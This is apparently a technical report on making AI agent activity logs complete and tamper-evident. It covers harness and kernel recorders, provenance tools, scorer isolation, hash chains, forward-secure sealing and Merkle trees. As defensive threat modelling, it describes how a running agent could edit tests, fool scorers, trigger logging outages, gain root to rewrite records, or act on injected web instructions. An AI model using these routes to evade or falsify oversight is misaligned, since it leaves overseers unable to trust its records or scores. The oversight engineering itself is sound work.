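The order of events matters as much as the location of the log. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the tool call as the point where a model's plan becomes an externally visible action, and they argue for checking permissions at every call. The tool call is also a good point at which to require a log entry.

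Anthropic's description of Managed Agents doesn't specify whether the harness waits for the log to confirm an entry before it runs a tool call. A design that does wait would handle the first call of the auth.ts job like this:

1. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness receives it outside the sandbox.
2. The harness sends an entry to a logging service on another machine, with identifiers for the run and the call, and the command itself.
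3. The logging service adds a sequence number and the time from its own clock, writes the entry to disk and sends a confirmation.
4. Once the harness has the confirmation, it passes the command to the sandbox.
5. The sandbox runs the tests and returns their output.
6. The harness sends the output to the logging service under the same call identifier and waits for another confirmation.
7. The harness passes the output to the model.

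The sandbox has no credential for the logging service and no network route to it. The harness has a credential that can add entries but can't edit or delete them.

If the sandbox dies while the tests are running, the log contains a request without a result, so an investigator knows the command may have run. Without the wait in step 3, the command could run and the harness could crash before the entry reached the log, leaving no trace of the call.

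The log still relies on the harness to send accurate entries and on the sandbox to return accurate test output. It also omits the other processes that the test command started, because the harness has access only to the command and its output.

### When recording fails

Sooner or later the disk will fill up or the logging service will stop responding. When that happens, NIST's control AU-5 requires alerting named people within a set time and taking whatever further action the organisation has chosen. NIST's examples are overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and ceasing to generate records. For an agent, the practical choices are to stop the task, buffer the entries or continue without logging.

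Stopping the agent when logging fails is the best way to keep the record complete. The design above does this because the harness never runs a call without a confirmed entry. Stopping loses work and sometimes leaves an operation half finished, and one failed logging service may stop many agents at once. If the running task can fill a shared disk, it can cause such a stoppage deliberately.

*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, includes a plan for testing whether its log stays complete under these conditions. Testers would restart the proxy, interrupt the service that makes decisions, and compare the calls that reached the tools with the log entries. Any call without an entry would count as a defect. This is a good test for other designs too, but *Mandato* reports no results from it.

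Buffering lets the agent keep working while the recorder holds entries in memory or on a local disk to send later. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), another security design for agents, buffers its audit log this way. But a crash destroys any entries still in memory, which are the ones recorded just before it. The buffer also needs the same protection as the log, because a task that can reach the buffer can remove an entry before the recorder sends it.

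*Governed MCP* (2026) gives an idea of how much time buffering saves. Its system adds an audit record to its hash chain in 0.73 microseconds, whereas durably writing a record for every decision would take about a millisecond, more than a thousand times as long. The design omits the durable write for that reason. This may be sensible for a busy gateway, but the same system spends about 358 milliseconds on a model-based safety check of each call it classifies, so an extra millisecond for a record that survives a crash seems worthwhile.

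An interruption can also leave Inspect's log incomplete. Inspect writes completed samples (individual test items) to the log during an evaluation, and UK AISI warns that running very many samples at once can leave few to recover if the run is interrupted. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that recovers crashed logs from separate buffer databases. An assessor should know if a log was recovered, because some of the work may still be missing.

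Carrying on without recording when the recorder fails is the easiest option and usually fine for debugging. It is a poor one where tampering is a concern, because an agent that can make the recorder fail can choose when the gap begins. At a minimum, the harness should count the calls it makes during the outage and log that number afterwards, so that readers don't mistake the gap for inactivity.

The choice can also depend on the action. An agent might keep reading files while the recorder buffers the entries, but stop before sending an email, deleting data or making a payment. AU-5 has a similar enhancement, in which a logging failure triggers a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a mode with limited functions, unless another means of logging is available. Other enhancements call for a warning when storage reaches a set percentage of capacity, real-time alerts for chosen failures, limits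 on network traffic based on log capacity, and a backup logging facility.

### The scorer needs the same protection

An assessor can have a perfect record of the run and still get a false score. If the auth.ts job is a benchmark item, the score depends on the tests, the program that runs them and the file that holds the result. The running task can change the score if it can write to any one of these, so the assessor should map write access to each, as with the log.

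The tests are the most exposed, because the agent has to work in the directory that normally contains them. After the run, the evaluator can copy the agent's source code into a fresh container, add a clean set of tests from outside and run them there, so that any earlier edits to the tests have no effect. But the tests execute the agent's code, so the process that runs them isn't fully trustworthy either. Where possible, a separate program outside the container should compare the code's answers with the expected ones and record the result.

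Inspect runs its scorers in the evaluation process on the host, except for any work they send to the sandbox. This protects the scorer's code and the result file but not the scorer's input. UK AISI warns that when scorers, graders and monitors read the agent's output or files from the sandbox, they are reading material the model controls. An agent can easily fool a scorer that looks for "all tests passed" in the output, wherever the scorer runs.

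Logs can also put the scorer at risk. Until late October 2026, rescoring an old log in Inspect could load a program file named in the log, so an altered log could have changed which code ran on the evaluator's machine. UK AISI has removed this behaviour and tells users to rescore only logs they trust.

The evaluator can also change the result. Inspect has commands to exclude samples in a finished log from its metrics and to score samples as empty attempts. There are good reasons to use these commands, such as when a sample's sandbox was broken, but readers who see only the final score should ask whether anyone used them and why.

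### What separation costs, and when to pay for it

Nian and colleagues report the delay added by Aegis, a checkpoint that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The delay stayed below 14.7 milliseconds in 95% of cases and below 23.1 milliseconds in 99%. These times include extracting the text of the call, making a round trip to the checkpoint over HTTP, classifying the risk and applying the policy. The same path produces signed records, but the list of timed steps doesn't include writing them to disk.

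At the median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a run of forty calls totals about a third of a second. Nian and colleagues put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds, so the same run would spend between forty seconds and twenty minutes waiting for the model. Cryptography is probably a small part of the 8.3 milliseconds. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a different system tested on one laptop, takes about 174 microseconds to run all its checks on a request with one tool call, and most of that time goes to verifying signatures. Neither figure covers a heavily loaded logging service on another continent, which could be much slower.

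Separation can even save time. When Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, the model could start without waiting for a container. The median time to the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%.

The more serious objection is that setting up accounts, containers and a logging service is too much work for someone fixing a few tests. People who find security measures tedious also tend to turn them off. For low-stakes work, the objection is right. In the earlier example with a 5% prior and a 10% chance of removal, perfect protection would lower the chance that a clean transcript hides a forbidden act only from 0.76% to 0.26%, and few developers would spend a day on that difference. If investigators start at 50% after an incident, the same protection lowers the chance from about 13% to 4.8%, which could well change their conclusion.

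One way to match the protection to the stakes would be:

| Use of the record | Minimum separation | If recording fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging one's own code | Same account | Carry on |
| Work on shared or production systems | Sandbox, with a copy of the log on another machine that only accepts additions | Buffer, but stop before irreversible actions |
| Benchmark scores that others will use | Harness, log and scorer outside the container | Stop and repeat the sample |
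| Tests of a model that may try to tamper | Harness, log and scorer outside a virtual machine or on another machine | Stop |
| Disputes over the operating company's own conduct | Another organisation administers the log | Stop, unless an independent second recorder is working |

People often learn the stakes of a task only afterwards. A developer may ask an agent to tidy up a test database and discover the next day that it was the production one. Nobody can move the recorder retroactively, so a company that lets agents use real credentials should probably send a copy of every run's events to a machine the agents can't administer, even when a run seems low-risk.

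## What can be seen from each observation point

Even a recorder that the running task cannot reach can miss most of what the task does. Suppose that during the auth.ts job, the agent uses its shell tool to run a script called cleanup.sh. The script deletes three old test files, sends one web request to a service that displays build results, and prints "done".

An operator could record an agent's actions at the harness or at a gateway (a proxy that carries traffic between the harness and the model). Other possible observation points are the operating-system kernel, the network exit (a proxy or firewall for traffic to the internet) and the service that receives the request.

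| Observation point | The command | The three deletions | The web request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool call and the output "done" | Nothing, unless the script prints it | Nothing, unless the script prints it |
| Gateway on the model's traffic | The tool call, and the output as the harness reported it | Nothing, unless the harness reports it | Nothing, unless the harness reports it |
| Kernel | The processes that started and the program each one ran | Three deletion calls with file paths, if the recorder covers deletions | A connection to a network address, usually without readable contents |
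| Network exit | Nothing | Nothing | Destination, time and size, with contents only if the exit decrypts traffic |
| Receiving service | Nothing | Nothing | The request as it arrived, and the account or key it used |

### Commands and reported results

The harness has the exact command, and usually the time, the directory and the exit code (a number a program returns to indicate success or failure). But the script controls its exit code as well as its output, so it could report success even if the second deletion failed.

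The harness log doesn't contain the names of the deleted files either, unless the agent wrote cleanup.sh earlier in the same run. In that case, the script's text is in an earlier tool call, and a reader can work out what the script should have done. This is weaker evidence than a record of what the script did, because another process may have changed the script before it ran, and a script that deletes everything in a folder deletes whatever is there at the time.

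*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a harness-level trace with a kernel-level one on a prepared task. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine then read the file. Langfuse, which logs model calls and tool calls, recorded the agent's own steps but not the unrelated program. The kernel recorder captured the whole chain but no prompts. Langfuse can follow work across several programs if each one passes on a shared identifier, but a script that an agent has just written won't normally do that.

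The gateway's log is a useful check on the harness because it contains the context the model received and the tool call the model produced. If a faulty harness logged the wrong command, someone could find the error by comparing the two logs. But the gateway depends on the harness for everything after the tool call. It receives the word "done" only as text that the harness includes in the next request to the model. Inspect has the same weakness when it records an agent whose harness runs in the sandbox.

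The gateway also has no direct record of steps that don't involve the model, such as a user approving the script. It records only the model calls that pass through it, so the operator should make sure the harness has no other credential for calling a model.

### Effects on the machine

Programs normally have to use system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to delete a file or open a network connection. A kernel recorder can therefore log these calls without relying on a script's output. For cleanup.sh, it could record the shell that ran the script, each deletion with its path and whether it succeeded, and the address the script connected to.

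It could do this only if someone had configured it to record those calls. Agent-Warden tracks when programs start and exit, and when they read, write or rename files. Its rules don't cover deletions or network connections, so it would miss both parts of the worked action. According to Cui and colleagues, it also misses some asynchronous and memory-mapped file operations. An assessor who hears that an agent had "kernel-level monitoring" should ask for the list of recorded calls.

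Even with full coverage, the log entry for a deletion normally includes the file's name but not its contents. If a web request is encrypted, as most are, the kernel handles only the encrypted bytes.

The kernel recorder's main assumption is that the kernel is sound. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges and that the component that loads their recorder is trustworthy. Whether this is reasonable depends on the sandbox. A recorder in the host's kernel can log what happens inside a container, because the two share that kernel. A virtual machine is a stronger sandbox and better protects a log kept on the host, but a recorder on the host can log little more than the machine's disk and network traffic. To log individual deletions, the operator usually has to put the recorder inside the virtual machine, where a task with root might be able to stop it.

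### The request after it leaves

The network exit can log which machine sent a request, where it went, when, and its size in bytes. If the traffic is encrypted, the exit can often record the name of the destination but not the page or the message. Some operators have the exit decrypt traffic, which gives a much better record but also puts passwords and customer data in the log.

A log at the network exit contains no information about local files or about traffic that takes another route. It also relies on whatever identifies the sender. If ten agents share one network address, the log may show that one of them contacted the build service but not which one. Giving each run its own address or proxy credential fixes this fairly easily.

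The receiving service has the best evidence that the request arrived and had an effect, such as marking the build as passed. Another organisation often runs the service, so neither the agent nor the operator's administrators can rewrite its log unless the service lets them. But the log covers only that service. It identifies the sender by an account or key, so if a developer and an agent use the same key, the log doesn't show which of them sent the request. The operator has little control over how long the service keeps its entries or whether it will share them.

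### Matching kernel events to the model's intentions

A single tool call can produce thousands of kernel events, mixed with events from every other program on the machine. Someone has to work out which events the call caused. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate this with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets a privileged user run small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs.

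AgentSight collects two streams. It copies the model's traffic at the encryption library, just before the library encrypts a request or just after it decrypts a response, so it needs no gateway. It also records system calls such as those that start programs, open files and make connections. A separate program then links the streams with three kinds of clue:

- *Process lineage.* It keeps a tree of which process started which, so it can trace an event back to the agent through several layers of scripts.
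- *Timing.* It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response from the model.
- *Matching text.* It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the details of later system calls.

Finally, a second language model reads the linked trace and reports anything suspicious.

Lineage should work well for cleanup.sh, because the harness started the shell that ran the script. Timing works only if the script is quick. If it first spends two seconds compiling something, the deletions fall outside the window. Matching text would connect the model's response to the launch of cleanup.sh, but not to the deleted files, because the response never named them.

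Zheng and colleagues ran three tasks with Claude Code, each three times with and without AgentSight. AgentSight slowed exploring a repository by 3.4%, writing code by 4.9% and compiling by 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. In one case study, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the run as a likely attack. The evaluation consists of case studies and gives no figure for how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong response.

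Delayed effects are harder to trace to an agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a script to run an hour later. The system's scheduler starts the script, perhaps after the agent has exited, so AgentSight can't use lineage or timing to connect the script to the agent.

AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues present as an improvement on AgentSight, handles this by assigning a numbered label to the part of the program that sends each new prompt to the model. Child processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens it. Labels also pass through network connections. So when the scheduler opens the script an hour later, the scheduler's actions carry the label of the original conversation.

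In tests with Claude Code, AgentLoupe slowed the same kinds of task by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, compared with 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on the same machine. AgentLoupe traced the scheduled script back to the conversation that produced it. In a second test, it linked a command run in one session to the instruction that caused it, which an earlier session had written to a file.

Bao and colleagues call the resulting links "definitive", which seems too strong. They tested two cases and acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. A process that opens one labelled file may pass the label on to unrelated work. In the scheduler test, one label covered five exchanges with the model, so a reader would still need other details to find the relevant one. The system calls they list don't include deletion, so AgentLoupe could label the process that ran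 cleanup.sh without recording that it deleted anything.

Agent-Warden passes labels between processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read the model's traffic. It reproduced the expected chain in all 30 runs of each configuration and slowed a synthetic workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. Its file labels don't survive a reboot, and Linux can discard them when memory runs short, so a script scheduled to run next month could easily lose its label.

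Even a correct match doesn't show why the agent acted. The combined record could show that the agent ran cleanup.sh, which deleted three test files. To tell whether the files were obsolete or were tests the agent couldn't get to pass, an investigator would also need to know what they contained and what the user had asked for. Bao and colleagues make the same point about changes to the system's schedule, which can be benign or malicious depending on the request that led to them.

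### Delayed and lost entries

Kernel logs of an agent's actions have two problems that predate AI agents. Entries can sit in an unprotected buffer before they reach safe storage, and they can be lost when the machine is busy.

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) explains why the buffer exists. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second, and stopping to store each one safely would make it unusably slow. Earlier systems therefore sent entries off in batches, sometimes tens of seconds apart. An attacker who gained full control of the machine might need only a few hundred milliseconds to erase the entries not yet sent.

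*CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) focuses on detecting such erasures. It adds each entry to a running digest inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system can't read or change. Other machines regularly request the latest entries and a signature covering them, check that the signature matches the entries, and keep a copy.

In a test with 100 machines, each machine challenged four others every 10 seconds. After one audit, the next arrived within 10 seconds in 98.4% of cases, and the longest gap was 27.96 seconds. Paccagnella and colleagues also replayed a known attack in which the intruder took full control and then erased the log. Other machines already had copies of everything except the last two seconds of the log, which included the entries that showed how the intruder had gained control. The next audit detected the erasure three seconds after it happened.

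HardLog is designed to save those entries as well. It sends them over USB to a small separate computer built from about $120 of parts. This device accepts new entries but deletes old ones only on an authenticated command from the administrator.

HardLog makes a program wait to start or change its permissions until the device has received the relevant log entry and everything else in the buffer. Entries for other events reach the device shortly after the event. In stress tests, the longest delay was under 15 milliseconds with a 1 MB buffer and 83 milliseconds with a 10 MB buffer.

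For cleanup.sh, the entry for the script's start would reach the device before the script ran. HardLog classes file deletions and network connections as less critical, so their entries could arrive up to 15 milliseconds after the event. Giving program starts priority makes sense for catching intruders, who usually need to start a program to take over the machine. With an agent, the deletion may itself be the harm, but its entry would still survive unless the task gained control of the kernel before the entry arrived.

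Entries can still be lost under load even if they are sent quickly. When the buffer fills up, the system has to discard entries or make programs wait. HardLog makes them wait. AgentSight reduces the volume by discarding events from outside the agent's process tree, so it also misses the scheduled script. AgentLoupe marks records of the model's traffic when it has lost part of the content.

Linux Audit, the standard Linux logging system, can lose entries under heavy load. When Paccagnella and colleagues used it to log over 40 kinds of system call, it couldn't keep up with two common benchmark suites. Linux Audit counts the entries it loses, and an assessor should ask for that count along with the log. If the count is above zero, the absence of a deletion entry is weak evidence that nothing was deleted, particularly if the running task generated the load.

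Ahmad and colleagues report a mean slowdown of 6.3% compared with no logging at all. Paccagnella and colleagues report that Custos adds 2% to 7% on top of ordinary logging, so its total slowdown isn't necessarily smaller. Both figures come from conventional software such as web servers and databases. The slowdown from either system would probably be smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, except while it is compiling or running tests.

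### Harness events that a tool-call log leaves out

The harness does a lot between tool calls, and these steps can change how a reader should interpret the calls. With a log of tool calls alone, all of the following histories could look much the same:

| Harness event | What might have happened around cleanup.sh |
|---|---|
| Context compaction | The user had asked the agent to keep the test files, but the summary dropped the instruction |
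| Memory write | In an earlier run, the agent had copied a note from a web page saying the files were safe to delete |
| Delegation | A subagent ran the script, and the main agent received only a short report |
| Retry | The harness ran the script again after a timeout, so the service received two requests |
| Approval | The user approved the script, and the agent then changed it |
| Rollback | The harness restored the three files afterwards but couldn't take back the web request |

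*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording these events as state transfers. A state transfer is a step in which the harness moves information between the model's context, the saved history, long-term memory and the outside environment. The paper lists eight kinds: observations, context assembly, compaction, memory writes, consolidation of memories, actions, rollbacks and delegation. Approvals and retries are fields in these records.

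The evidence they cite suggests that the gaps matter. In one set of tests, compaction methods preserved an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks for rule violations. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, partly because it couldn't tell which actions a user had approved.

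A rollback can also leave behind state that neither the files nor the transcript would show. A model server often keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, to avoid processing it again. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which results left over from an abandoned branch changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although that branch's text was no longer in the request.

The record they propose has six groups of fields:

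1. The kind of transfer, the step, the session, the time, and a digest of the previous record, which links the records into a hash chain.
2. Who or what acted, on whose behalf, and with what permission, including an approval's identifier and how many times the harness has used it.
3. The identifiers and digests of the information that went in, with labels for how far to trust it and how sensitive it is.
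4. The same details for the information that came out, with pointers to full transcripts stored elsewhere.
5. The checks that the harness ran, their results, and the user's constraints in force at the time.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the saved versions of the environment, transcript and memory, and for the model server's stored results if the server reveals them.

For the approval case in the table, the second group would show which approval the harness relied on. If the harness had also stored a digest of the approved script, a different digest at the time of the call would show that the script had changed. A digest of the command alone wouldn't show the change, because the command would still be "run cleanup.sh".

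Most of these fields are short. Shah and Kathrotia estimate 512 bytes an event, or about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand transfers. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The estimate excludes the full text and screenshots. Screenshots could bring a thousand transfers to hundreds of megabytes or more. In their implementation, records averaged 524 bytes. The median write time was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for most kinds of record and 81.6 microseconds for compaction records.

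Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults (16.7%) and the full records revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms from either. The comparison favours the new records because Shah and Kathrotia also chose the faults. They used six types, with 20 runs each, and most involved transfers that a tool-call log doesn't cover. The result is good evidence that a tool-call log can't reveal a bad compaction or rollback, but little evidence of how often either causes trouble in practice.

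These records are also reliable only if the harness records actions accurately. Shah and Kathrotia assume an attacker can't modify the harness, and they leave open how to handle unlogged side channels or a flood of events. A record of the action would contain the command to run cleanup.sh but not the three deletions, so such a record doesn't replace a kernel recorder.

### Missing reasoning

An investigator may also want to know why the agent ran the script. Many models produce reasoning text before they act, which could show, for example, that the model had noticed the tests were failing. But the model's provider decides whether to return all of that text, a summary, an encrypted block that only the provider can read, or nothing.

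The harness and the gateway can record only what they receive. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy the same traffic on the same machine, so they can't recover reasoning text that is missing from it. A summary is better than nothing, but it might omit a sentence an investigator needs. At a minimum, each log entry should record whether the reasoning was full, summarised, encrypted or absent. Otherwise a reader could mistake a short summary for evidence that the model did little reasoning.

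Even the full text wouldn't establish the agent's motives. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write their records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Reasoning text deserves roughly the same treatment as the agent's closing summary, with admissions given more weight than innocent explanations.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe each use a second language model, which only infers the agent's intentions from the trace. AgentLoupe's model gave confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90 in its two case studies, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured the model's accuracy, so an investigator should treat its findings as leads to check.

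### Which pairs to combine

A second record helps most if it covers the same action and if whoever could alter the first can't alter the second. Recording a run of cleanup.sh in both the harness and the kernel of one laptop covers the command and its effects, which is very useful for debugging. But anyone with administrator rights on that laptop, or a task that gained those rights, could probably change both records.

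A gateway on another machine and a kernel recorder on the host are a better pair for recording the command and the deletions. The agent runs in a container, and the host sends its kernel entries to a third machine that only accepts additions. To hide the deletions completely, the running task would have to suppress the kernel entries before they left the host and also alter the gateway's copy of the command. The operating company's administrators might still be able to change both. If the company uses another firm's model, the provider's log of requests and responses could replace the gateway's, so that no single organisation would control both records. The company would need to arrange this in advance, because the provider may otherwise delete its log within weeks or never keep one.

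The web request is easier, because the receiving service is often already independent. Its log of what arrived can be compared with the network exit's log of what left. If the service logged a request that the exit didn't, the request took another route or someone else used the key. The gateway's log can then help identify which tool call, if any, caused the request.

Nobody outside the operator normally has a record of files deleted from a local disk. If the operator expects disputes about particular files, it could keep them on storage that another organisation runs and give the agent access only through that service. The other organisation could then log each deletion request.

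## Making later changes detectable: hash chains, evolving keys and Merkle trees

A recorder stores what it observes as entries that someone may later be able to change. Cryptography can't stop a person who controls the storage from changing entries, but it can let a reader detect the change. To do so, the reader needs something that person couldn't also change, such as a 32-byte digest saved on another machine. The operator then has to protect a few bytes instead of a whole log, though it still matters who can access those bytes.

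### A chain of five entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

A hash chain applies the function to each entry together with the previous digest. If r_i is entry number i and h_i is its digest, then

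h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

where h_0 is an agreed starting value. Each digest depends on every earlier entry and on their order. The latest one is the log head.

Suppose the auth.ts run produced five entries, and someone later changes the third to "list the test files":

| i | Entry as first written | Original digest | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests: three failures | h_1 | h_1 |
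| 2 | Read auth.ts | h_2 | h_2 |
| 3 | Run cleanup.sh | h_3 | h_3′ |
| 4 | Edit auth.ts | h_4 | h_4′ |
| 5 | Run the tests: all pass | h_5 | h_5′ |

If the editor leaves the old digests in place, a reader who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 3. But anyone who can rewrite the file can also recompute h_3, h_4 and h_5 in well under a second, producing a valid chain. Dropping entries 4 and 5 is even easier, because the first three entries already form a valid chain that ends in h_3.

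A copy of h_5 stored where the editor can't change it exposes both changes. The edited log ends in h_5′ and the shortened one in h_3, and neither matches the copy. If the copy also includes the number of entries, the reader can tell that the shortened log is missing two.

A reader with an older copy can detect fewer changes. With only h_3, they could detect the edit to entry 3, but not the removal or replacement of entries 4 and 5. With no outside copy, they could detect little beyond accidents and careless edits.

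The digest depends on an entry's exact bytes. JSON allows a program to write the same fields in a different order, which changes the digest but not the content. Recorders therefore need to put each entry into a fixed form before hashing it, or a harmless reordering during export could look like tampering.

### What a signature adds

A hash chain contains no secret, so an editor can recompute it. A digital signature adds a secret, the private key that the recorder uses to sign the log head. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Since the head, h_5, depends on the whole log, one signature covers all five entries. An editor without the private key can recompute the digests but can't sign the new head.

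Signatures alone don't make truncation detectable. If the recorder signed every head as it went, its signature on h_3 is genuine, so a log cut off after entry 3 passes the check. The reader has to learn from another source that the run continued.

A signature also does not identify the recorder if the running task can use the key. A security chip or a separate signing service can prevent the task from copying the key, but the task may still submit an altered head and get a valid signature back. The recorder and the task need separate credentials so that the signing service can tell their requests apart.

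An ordinary signing key stays the same throughout a run. If an agent gains administrator rights in its fortieth call, it may obtain a key that can re-sign the records of the previous thirty-nine calls.

### Changing the key after every entry

In 1997, the cryptographers Bellare and Yee described a property called forward integrity. A log has forward integrity if someone who takes over the recorder cannot forge the entries it wrote before the takeover without detection. The recorder achieves this by regularly replacing its key and erasing the old one.

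Schneier and Kelsey describe a full scheme in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, with a journal version in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). A machine that an intruder might take over writes the log, and a trusted machine elsewhere checks it. Instead of signatures, the scheme uses message authentication codes, which are short tags made and checked with the same secret key.

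1. Before the first entry, the two machines agree on a secret starting key, A_0.
2. For entry j, the logging machine hashes the current key A_j with the entry's type. The result is an encryption key, which it uses to encrypt the entry.
3. It adds the encrypted entry and its type to a hash chain, which gives a new digest Y_j.
4. It computes an authentication code for Y_j with the key A_j.
5. It writes the type, the encrypted entry, the digest and the code to the log.
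6. It computes the next key as a hash of the current one, A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_j), and erases A_j and the encryption key.

The trusted machine has A_0, so it can derive every later key and check every code. An intruder who takes over after entry 40 finds only A_41. They can compute A_42 and all later keys, but they can't reverse the hash function to get A_40, so they can't produce a valid code for an altered version of entry 40 or any earlier entry.

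The intruder can still delete entries. To make that detectable, Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing entry. An intruder who cuts the log after entry 30 can't write a valid closing entry in position 31, because the machine has already erased the key needed to write it. The shortened log therefore has no valid closing entry. A crash can also leave a log without one, so a reader has to rule that out before concluding that someone deleted entries.

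The scheme also helps when logs contain passwords or customer data, because the trusted machine can give an auditor the encryption keys for only selected entries. The auditor can read those entries but can't forge them, because nobody can derive A_j from an encryption key.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an intruder takes over the logging machine, because the intruder then controls what it logs. The intruder might, for example, log a phony attack hours after the real one. They also note that cryptography can't prevent deletion, which takes write-once hardware or a paper printout. Their scheme would be unnecessary if the logging machine had a fast, reliable and constant connection to the trusted one, because it could just send each entry there.

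How much of an agent's log is protected depends on when the task gains control of the recorder. Suppose the recorder runs under a separate account, the harness waits for an entry before it runs each command, and the agent becomes root with its twelfth command. By then, the recorder has written the entry for that command and erased the key. The task can't forge the entries for its first twelve requests, including the one that gave it root.

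If the agent and the recorder share an account on a laptop, the agent's first command can read the current key. The agent can then edit the record of the entire run as if it were a plain text file. So an operator should decide where the recorder runs before choosing its cryptography.

The machine must also delete old keys irretrievably, and Schneier and Kelsey assume that it can. A snapshot or backup of a virtual machine may contain an old key, and anyone who can read that key can forge every entry from that key onward.

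### Sealing in the systemd journal

Many Linux machines already include a version of this. The journal, which is the logging service of systemd, the system manager in most Linux distributions, has an optional feature called Forward Secure Sealing. According to *journalctl(1)*, the manual page for the journal's reading tool, one setup command generates two keys. The sealing key stays on the machine and changes at fixed intervals. The administrator should store the verification key somewhere else.

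The default interval is 15 minutes. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues give an example of a log at 8:35. The journal has sealed the messages from 8:01, 8:04 and 8:13 with one key and the message from 8:16 with the next, and has destroyed both keys. It hasn't yet sealed the message from 8:32. An intruder who breaks in at 8:35 can change that message and gets the key for 8:30 to 8:45 and all later keys.

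A coding agent could start and finish the whole auth.ts job in the fifteen minutes between two seals, and a task that became root near the end could then rewrite the record of everything it had done. Dörre and Ottenhues note that protecting events just before a break-in is outside the journal's scope. Investigators often want those events most. A shorter interval helps but uses more processor time.

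The verification key has to stay secret, unlike the public key for a signature. In *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, Poettering (2021), one of systemd's developers, told a developer who wanted to keep the key unprotected on the same device as the log that "all bets are off" in that case. Poettering also warned about clock changes, because the sealing key changes with time. If the clock jumps forward, the journal can advance the key several steps at once, but if it jumps back, the journal has usually erased the key it would need.

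Ghaf is a Linux-based platform that uses forward secure sealing. Its documentation, *Forward Secure Sealing*, tells administrators to copy the verification keys to secure offline storage immediately after the first boot. The originals also need to be kept where the task can't read them. Ghaf also writes a small receipt when setup or recovery creates an archive that may later fail the standard check for innocent reasons. This is sensible, because people who see frequent false alarms tend to stop investigating them.

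Dörre and Ottenhues, in work that first appeared as a 2023 preprint, found three flaws in journal sealing that had been there since the feature was introduced in 2012. One let an intruder forge entries for any past time, another let them cut off part of the log, and the third let them hide entries from someone viewing the log through a filter. In all three cases, the program that checks the seals reported no problem.

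The cryptography was sound, but the tool had left out some checks. It now checks that no old entry was sealed with a key that is too recent, and that the sealed periods have no gaps. Systemd 255 includes both fixes. An assessor who receives a sealed journal should ask which systemd version was used to check it, and run the check again with a current version on a separate machine.

### Merkle trees

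A reader needs every entry to check a hash chain. This is manageable for a run of forty calls, but a company might keep one log for millions of agent actions and want to prove to an outside auditor that it contains a particular entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a classic hash chain; their prototype does it with 3 KB.

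The prototype uses a Merkle tree. The logger hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting digests in pairs until one remains. This last digest, the root, is the log head. If anyone changes an entry, every digest on the path from that entry to the root changes. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes the same structure in Trillian, a program for running such logs.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Take a log with eight entries and a reader who has the root and wants to check entry 3:

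1. The reader hashes entry 3.
2. The logger supplies the digest of entry 4. The reader hashes the two digests together and gets the digest for entries 3 and 4.
3. The logger supplies the digest for entries 1 and 2. The reader combines it with the previous result to get the digest for entries 1 to 4.
4. The logger supplies the digest for entries 5 to 8. The reader combines the two halves and compares the result with the root.

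The proof needs three digests for a log of eight entries, and one more each time the log doubles. A log of 2^20 entries (just over a million) needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor sees the text of one entry and only digests of the rest, which is useful when the other entries concern other customers.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old root is the digest for entries 1 to 4, so the logger only has to supply the digest for entries 5 to 8. If hashing the two together gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs whose sizes aren't powers of two need a few more digests, but a proof for a million entries still takes at most 21 digests.

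Certificate Transparency uses both proofs on a large scale. It is a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The technical standard RFC 9162 defines its current version. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

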